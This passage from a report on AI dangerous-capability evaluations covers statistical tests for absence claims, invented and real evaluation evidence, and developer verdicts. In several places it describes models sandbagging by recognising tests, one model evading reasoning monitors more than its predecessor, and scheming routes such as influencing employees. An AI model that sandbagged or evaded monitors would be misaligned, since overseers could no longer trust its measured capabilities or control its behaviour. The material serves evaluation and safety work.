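The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted risk by the number of claims. For ten capabilities, the developer would test each at the 0.5% level. To support a limit of 1%, each capability would need 528 failures and no successes, instead of 299.

A developer can move from one situation into the other without noticing. Suppose four of five routes pass and the fifth doesn't, and the developer narrows the claim to the four that passed. The claim now depends on the results, so Berger's guarantee no longer applies. If all five routes were exactly at the limit, at least one would pass by luck about 23% of the time, and the developer would report any that passed as closed. The developer can prevent this by committing to the list of routes before testing.

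### Tests too small for their claims

Researchers in other fields also mistake weak tests for evidence of absence. In many studies, the researcher starts by assuming that there is no effect and looks for evidence against that assumption. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) points out that under this approach, anyone who wants a null result can get one by running a very small study. The paper recommends two alternatives, including *equivalence testing*, in which the researcher specifies the largest effect that would still be negligible, assumes that the true effect is at least that large, and looks for evidence against that assumption. With this method, a small study fails to support absence.

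Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the same idea to AI evaluations in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Their test starts by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold $p_0$. The evaluator may conclude that the rate is lower only if the results make that assumption implausible. They derive exact versions of the test for small samples and calculate its power. For evaluations of several capabilities, they offer the Bonferroni correction and the less strict Simes method, which considers the ordered p-values together.

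They also describe a sequential procedure, which lets the evaluator check the results after every attempt and stop early. It is based on the *sequential probability ratio test*, which compares how well two success rates explain the results so far. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the developer hopes for a rate of 0.1%. Each failure makes the lower rate slightly more credible, by a factor of $0.999/0.99 \approx 1.009$, while each success makes it ten times less credible. If the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of a false claim and wants a 92% chance of supporting a true one, as in the test with 473 attempts, the evaluator could stop after 322 straight failures. One success along the way would add about 255 attempts. According to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, their procedure needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. It allows for the repeated checks in advance, unlike the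 improvised extension from 299 attempts to 473.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting negative results were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The conference's website has only the paper's abstract, which doesn't identify these evaluations or give their sample sizes, so readers can't use it to check how serious the shortfalls were. The finding is plausible because the requirements are demanding. For example, a test with ten attempts has no power at a threshold of 1%, because even ten failures can't support the claim that the success rate is below that threshold.

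Trials with people are also difficult because some participants will succeed without the model. Under the rewritten claim about infrastructure attacks, at most 10% of people with the model would reach the apprentices' score, compared with 5% of people without it. If the model makes no difference, a trial of 29 people with the model has only about a 23% chance of producing no successes. The developer would need close to 200 participants to have an 80% chance of showing that a true rate of 5% is below 10%.

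Comparing two models' rates of harmful answers takes more prompts than bounding the rate of one. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Bounding one model's rate below 1% takes 299 prompts if none of the answers is harmful. A test can therefore be large enough to put a useful upper limit on a new model's rate but too small to show that the model is safer than its predecessor.

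### What more attempts cannot repair

All these calculations assume that each attempt provides fresh evidence. If an evaluator runs 30 prompts ten times each, and the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the 300 failures amount to only 30. The upper limit is then 9.5%, not 1%. In less extreme cases, statisticians approximate the effective number of attempts as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

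where $m$ is the number of attempts in each group of similar ones and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, an evaluator loses about 70% of the apparent sample.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one attempt. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, in which four of 328 test prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate what share of prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would get one. When a skilled tester sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, the whole series counts as one attempt. A second attempt requires starting again with a different expert, or at least without the earlier results.

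Even genuinely independent attempts can all fail for a reason unrelated to the model's ability. The model may not be trying, or the test software may be broken. Let $c$ be the probability that the test would show no success even if the model were capable. Then

$$P(\text{no success}\mid\text{capable}) \;=\; c+(1-c)(1-p)^n \;\ge\; c$$

If $c$ is 10%, a clean result can multiply the odds that the capability is absent by at most ten, however large $n$ is. With 299 attempts and a success rate of 1%, the factor is already about seven. Thousands more attempts would add very little, so the time would be better spent reducing $c$.

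Evaluators can measure how often a test misses an ability by running it on a reference model known to have that ability, such as a password-locked model. In an illustration from Kaur, an expert's campaign succeeds against a capable model 90% of the time and gives a false alarm with an incapable one 10% of the time. A single failed campaign is then nine times as likely with the incapable model as with the capable one. If the false-alarm rate were 85%, the factor would be only 1.5, so evaluators need to know both rates. The reference model also has to behave like the model under test. If only the model under test detects evaluations and underperforms, the measured 90% is too high.

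If a model fails every task in a test set, that places no limit on its success rate on different tasks, including the real one, unless the evaluator has evidence that connects them. In the Cooling Tower exercise, for instance, hundreds more runs that ended in the office network would have provided no evidence about Claude Mythos Preview's skill with industrial controls. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to set upper limits on capabilities as one of the fundamental limitations of evaluations. This is true of capabilities in general, but an evaluator can still set a limit on the success rate for a defined set of tasks and a fixed set-up.

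Random sampling can also miss a rare input that makes a large difference. Wu and colleagues prove that an evaluator who sees only a model's answers can't, in general, distinguish perfect performance from performance with a few errors, because the errors may all be on questions the evaluator didn't ask. The same problem arises when a model fails on almost every input but succeeds on a few. For example, an evaluator could collect thousands of failures from Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models without ever trying the password.

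Attempts on the listed routes don't reduce the probability $u$ that an unlisted route works. Suppose 299 clean rounds have brought the limit for the listed routes to 1%, and the developer puts $u$ at 6%. The total is 7%, and ten times as many clean rounds would lower it only to 6.1%.

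## Judging the whole argument and deciding under remaining doubt

When testing ends, some routes to the capability may have failed, one may have worked and the rest may be untested. Averaging these results makes no sense, because one working route is enough for the capability to be present. A reviewer has to find the strongest claim the evidence supports, and then someone has to decide what to do about the remaining doubt.

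### An invented file

Suppose a developer claims that technically educated people with no security training will complete a certain simulated network attack in fewer than 1% of attempts made between 1 November 2026 and 30 April 2027. The claim covers people who each have $1,000 and three weeks and use version V of a model through its public interface. The developer and an outside team listed eight routes, and the table gives the evidence for each. All the figures are invented.

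A route is *closed by test* if the results put its success rate below 1% with 95% confidence. It is *closed through a shared step* if it requires a step that the actor cannot do. In this file, two of the routes share this step, so blocking it closes only those two. A route is *open* if the results indicate a success rate above 1%. Every other route is *untested*, including any whose test was too small.

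| Route | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 299 attempts, no successes | Closed by test |
| Retrieval, with software manuals in the prompt | 299 attempts, no successes | Closed by test |
| Agent software, up to 50 million tokens per run | 473 attempts as planned, one success | Closed by test |
| Further training | Needs the ability to change the weights, which the public interface doesn't offer | Closed through a shared step |
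| Further training with manuals and agent software | Needs the same ability | Closed through a shared step |
| A second model does the planning | 50 attempts, no successes | Untested |
| A person works with the model for three weeks | 40 volunteers, three finished | Open |
| A person works with both models | None | Untested |

The seventh row shows that the original claim is almost certainly false. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance that three or more of 40 volunteers would finish would be below 1%. More runs on the other routes can't change this conclusion. However, the trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the model helped these people. They might have done as well with a search engine.

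The 50 failures with a second model don't establish a pass, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to 5.8%. The marks for the two training routes depend on the same fact about access, so both become invalid if the developer starts offering fine-tuning to customers.

The tests that closed the three routes could also share a flaw. Suppose version V can do the exercise by all three routes, and each test has an independent 10% chance of missing this. All three would miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if they miss it for a shared reason, such as the model detecting that it is being tested and performing below its ability, all three would miss it 10% of the time. The one success in 473 attempts helps here because it shows that the scoring program can at least register a success.

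The strongest conclusion that a reviewer can draw is much narrower than the original claim:

> Between 1 November 2026 and 30 April 2027, version V, working unattended through its public interface, completes the simulated attack in fewer than 1% of attempts in each of three conditions: from memory, with the manuals supplied, and with the tested agent software at up to 50 million tokens per run.

Even this assumes that the tests shared no flaw and that the developer doesn't change version V during those six months. It may also be of little use to whoever decides on the release, because the real users will be people, and the route that involves people is open.

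### Whether evaluations can set an upper limit

The narrowed conclusion still sets an upper limit on what the model can do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that evaluations can't establish such a limit, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have seen the best a model can do. Testing the steps of a task separately doesn't solve this, because a model that narrowly fails at every step might still learn what it lacks from material in its prompt.

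Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse. People can only misuse the abilities they manage to bring out, so evaluators have to be better than attackers at bringing out the model's abilities and thinking of ways to use them, but they don't have to find its true limit. Evaluators can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training and the freedom to fine-tune it. Those advantages largely disappear if an attacker steals the weights, and they may not be enough against a state, whose abilities are secret. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators could outdo attackers in principle, but that current evaluations are extremely likely to fall short.

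They allow no such exception for an AI system that pursues aims of its own. It might use abilities that evaluators failed to bring out, and evaluators can't train a model to display a superhuman ability if nobody has examples of it.

The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* is more favourable, treating the argument as good enough for systems with sufficiently low capabilities. Confidence should fall as test results approach the threshold, because it then matters more whether the tests measure the real dangerous ability, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging. A developer of a more capable system therefore needs other arguments too, such as arguments about safeguards against misuse.

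The two positions are closer than they seem. Barnett and Thiergart are right that failures alone never set an upper limit. In the invented file, the 1% limit depends on assumptions about the actor, the software and the budget, and each needs its own defence. AISI is also right that such assumptions are sometimes easy to defend, as they are for GPT-2. The harder question is how to tell whether a system is far below a threshold or just below it.

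AISI's own experience shows how difficult this is. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. None of the three models had an intermediate success rate, so Sol's failures didn't show how close it or its successors were to completing the attack. To measure that, evaluators need partial credit or easier versions of the task.

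A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. This makes the successes somewhat less impressive and may partly explain why AISI's prediction was wrong. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures are more informative than AISI had planned, because the test was easier.

The industry has a rough procedure for taking account of how far a model is from a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three kinds of assessment that developers can use in order. They first compare a new model with one already judged safe, which is usually enough for models well behind the leading ones. If the new model isn't clearly weaker, they test whether it can get an attacker past the steps that experts consider bottlenecks. If it can get an attacker past all of them, they simulate large parts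 of the whole attack, for instance with novices who work with and without the model. Simulations are expensive, but they don't depend on experts having identified the right bottlenecks.

### What developers have concluded about their models

Only some of developers' published verdicts claim that a capability is absent. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a weapons threshold, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution. Neither decision required the company to show that the capability was present or absent. Anthropic did make an absence claim in September 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached its threshold for novel weapons.

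OpenAI's recent documents contain both kinds of verdict. OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It also made an absence claim, stating without qualification that none of them reached High in AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The blogger thezvi quotes its verdicts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI determined that both models meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry, and that only Astra meets the High threshold in AI self-improvement.

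The cybersecurity verdict is the easiest to support, because one successful route is enough to establish it. The biology verdict is more complicated, because OpenAI's classification of a model as High implies that the model has not reached the Critical threshold, which covers a model that enables an expert to develop a novel threat.

Two other accounts describe some of the biology tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes several of the newer ones from OpenAI's system card, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) summarises its independent assessment. SecureBio had access to a "railfree" version without biological safeguards, one of the advantages over attackers that Barnett and Thiergart have in mind.

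| Route | Test | Result for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly recall | SecureBio's virology questions | About 61%, against 21.6% for experts |
| Tools and scaffolding | Rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers about them | 77.9% to 106.6% across tasks, above the published baseline on some |
| Tools and scaffolding | Get past software that screens DNA orders | 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8% |
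| A long unattended run | Sequitur Research's simulation of several weeks of laboratory work on three harmless organisms | Large improvements, according to thezvi |
| People with the model | Two experts in pandemic science ask for ideas about threats | "Weakness" in open-ended ideation |

The experts concluded that the model struggles to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats, which is the strongest evidence in the table that it is below Critical. But they used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate somebody without specialist knowledge. An expert might supply the creative idea and need the model only for the work that follows. The pilot can't rule out that route because it didn't test it.

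OpenAI's document acknowledges that no threshold yet exists for a concerning result in the laboratory simulation. Until someone sets one, a result on that test can inform a judgement but can't show whether a route is open or closed.

The results also conflict. Scores on OpenAI's own tests for the High level fell slightly, Sequitur found large improvements, and SecureBio found gains in some areas and losses in others. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and thezvi suspects that the model was in effect sandbagging. The results may also differ because the tests measure different things, and a model can improve at long practical tasks while getting worse at written questions. A reviewer could check for sandbagging by repeating the lower-scoring tests in a form that the model is less likely to recognise.

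Results for another OpenAI model show how much a verdict can depend on how refusals are scored. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a biology model released on 30 October. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no additional training, but different limits on what it will answer. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, the biology model refused 9.4% of the questions and scored 78.3%, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%. Dividing each score by the share of questions answered gives roughly 86% for the biology model and 89% for GPT-6 Astra. The division is approximate because each score is based on the most common of 32 answers, but it suggests that the 15-point gap comes mostly from refusals.

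OpenAI also calculated a score for GPT-Rosalind-6 that counts every refusal as a correct answer. This raised the score from 78.3% to 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indication of High capability. After this adjustment, the model passed the High mark on three of four tests, which is OpenAI's reason for keeping the High classification. The adjustment sets an upper limit on the number of correct answers that refusals could have hidden in this test. It doesn't cover wrong answers that a model gives on purpose, or what the model could do with better tools.

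On the same day, OpenAI corrected one of SecureBio's results for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%. The original score came from a run with web search switched on, while the models in the comparison had no web search. The 59.2% score is the right one for comparing models, but a claim that the capability is absent should use the 61.6% score if it concerns people who can search the web.

### DeepMind's case, reworked for a customer

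A reviewer who finds an open route can send the whole argument back for redesign. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026, describes a trial of such a review. A team of four, supported by two others, spent 12 weeks examining whether an imaginary company, RobotCorp, could rely on Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming. RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people, and its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

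It could not. DeepMind's claim covered deployment inside Google, where DeepMind could make assumptions about how well people would oversee the model. The claim was also about severe harm, which the external reviewers had taken to mean losses above $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted losses from faulty code to stay below $10 million, so a model could cause losses a hundred times RobotCorp's limit without contradicting DeepMind's claim. The team also found significant defeaters that it could not resolve. One of them, that scaffolding, tools and memory could make a model stealthier, remains open.

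The team changed what it was deciding instead of trying to repair the argument that the model was incapable. It first narrowed the decision from general use across the company to a coding agent for the product development team. Then it widened the system under review to include the robots' surroundings, the software development process and the way the company learns from mistakes. This gave it more places to add controls that detect or limit harm. Finally, it changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in developing the controls and gathering evidence for a later decision on deployment.

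That last change matters most, because the team had little evidence that the new controls would work and had not analysed the remaining risk. A favourable answer would therefore permit more work but not deployment. The trial was also a role-playing exercise with an invented company, so it shows that the redesign is possible but not whether the resulting system would be safe.

The team found two routes it had not considered when it compared its case with a report on insider risk by the UK's National Protective Security Authority. An AI system could influence employees, or it could help a malicious person get access to systems and data. Neither route requires the agent to write bad code. The team concluded that both deserved more investigation than it had time for.

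### What to do about a route that stays open

The developer in the invented file can test further, narrow the claim, restrict the system, or assume the capability is present and rely on safeguards.

More testing makes sense when a route hasn't been tested enough and each test is cheap. If the 50 attempts with a second model cost $10 each, another 249 would cost about $2,500 and bring the total to the required 299. Adding attempts is legitimate here because 50 failures could never have counted as a pass, so the model isn't getting a second chance. More testing is a poor response to the route with people, because that route has already succeeded three times and repeating trials until one comes out well would only hide the problem.

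Narrowing the claim is honest if the decision based on it is narrowed to match. A developer can leave people out of the claim and still use it to support a product that runs unattended inside a company. But if the developer then releases the model to the public, the claim leaves out the most likely users. The question of whether a case becomes coherent "only by narrowing the system boundary", listed in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component*, helps catch this.

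It also suggests asking two things about anything a decision-maker doesn't fully understand: how well he understands it, and whether the decision depends on it. The same questions apply to untested routes. Even if the developer never lets two models work together, that route still matters because users can connect the models themselves. But if a route requires specialised equipment that the actor in the claim could not get, the decision may not depend on testing it.

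A developer can also restrict the system or its users. OpenAI doesn't offer GPT-Rosalind-6 to the public. According to Infobae, organisations must show a legitimate mission in the life sciences and a credible use, limit access to authorised users, and have qualified people review the results before they inform experiments, publications or other important decisions. The weights are the same as GPT-6 Astra's, so the restriction limits who can use the capability without removing it. The developer then has to defend claims about who gets access, such as that its checks would detect a false application.

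The last option is to proceed as if the capability were present. A simple calculation shows why this can be reasonable long before anyone has proved that it is. Let $q$ be the probability that the model has the capability, $L$ the expected loss if it does and the developer adds no safeguards, $e$ the share of that loss that safeguards would prevent, and $C$ their cost. The safeguards are worth having if

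$$q\,e\,L > C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{C}{e\,L}$$

Suppose the safeguards cost $2 million and would prevent 80% of an expected loss of $500 million. They are then worth having if $q$ is above 0.5%. Tests in which nothing went wrong can easily leave more doubt than that. For a catastrophic harm, $L$ is much larger and the required $q$ is even smaller, although any figure for $L$ will be a rough guess.

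The drawbacks of safeguards include harm to legitimate users. GPT-6 Astra refused nearly three in ten questions on the risk-knowledge test, and some people who ask such questions in practice are doing medical research. If developers left that harm out of the calculation, it would justify heavy restrictions on almost every model.

Safeguards also need separate tests, because a test of the finished product can miss a failure in one of them. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the separate biological classifiers switched off, leaving only the model's own training to stop it from helping users get past DNA screening. It refused 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. Every version tested with the full production safeguards refused every request, so an evaluator who tested only those versions would have missed this failure. The failure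 mattered because attackers can sometimes get around classifiers, and developers switch them off for some trusted customers. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings four days after it got access, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

The AI Security Institute expects that arguments based on safeguards will usually still rest on some claim that the system lacks a capability. For example, a developer who relies on safeguards against human misuse has to show that the system can't cause the harm on its own initiative. A developer who relies on monitoring the model's written reasoning has to show that the model can't evade the monitor. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors than GPT-6 Astra. Each of these claims therefore needs its own list of routes to the capability, and its own review when the next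 model arrives.

### When to reopen a claim

An absence claim can become false even if the tests behind it were sound. A developer should list in advance the changes that will reopen it and name someone to watch for them. In the invented file, the list could look like this:

| Change | Evidence to review |
|---|---|
| New tools or agent software | The agent route and every combination that includes it |
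| Cheaper computing | Every route on which the actor's budget limited the test |
| Published or stolen weights, or a new fine-tuning service | Both routes with further training |
| A new version of the model or new safeguard settings | All the tests, starting with those most similar to the change |
| A new kind of ability, such as understanding video | The whole map of routes, since some may be new |
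| New users or terms of access | The actor in the claim and the routes with people |
| A success or an incident elsewhere | Any route that resembles it |
| A corrected test or a new verdict on a reference model | Every conclusion that relied on it |

Zero Energy reports a median cost per successful run of $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests how quickly costs can change. At those prices, $1,000 pays for two runs with the older model and five with the newer one. If the success rate per run stays at 1%, the chance of at least one success rises from about 2% to about 5%. Part of the difference in cost comes from the newer model working faster, but a price cut on an unchanged model would affect the claim in the same way.

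The Frontier Model Forum advises that a new ability which could help with laboratory work may justify a thorough assessment, even if the model scores below the leading models on ordinary benchmarks. One example might be the ability to follow a video of someone's experiment, which could remove an obstacle that written advice can't. Basic computer use or a longer prompt may not require new tests. The developer needs an expert to judge which obstacles the new ability removes, and should record why if nobody repeats the tests.

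A claim should expire even if nobody notices any of these changes. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget. If a claim covers six months, a developer could schedule the next tests after four months to leave time to act on a bad result.

How much time the developer needs depends on what it can still undo. The RobotCorp team raised this problem when it considered withdrawing its coding agent. It listed the delay between detection and response, growth in the model's abilities during the period the claim covers, and code already in products customers have bought. Withdrawing the agent would not remove that code from the robots, just as a developer can't recall published weights.
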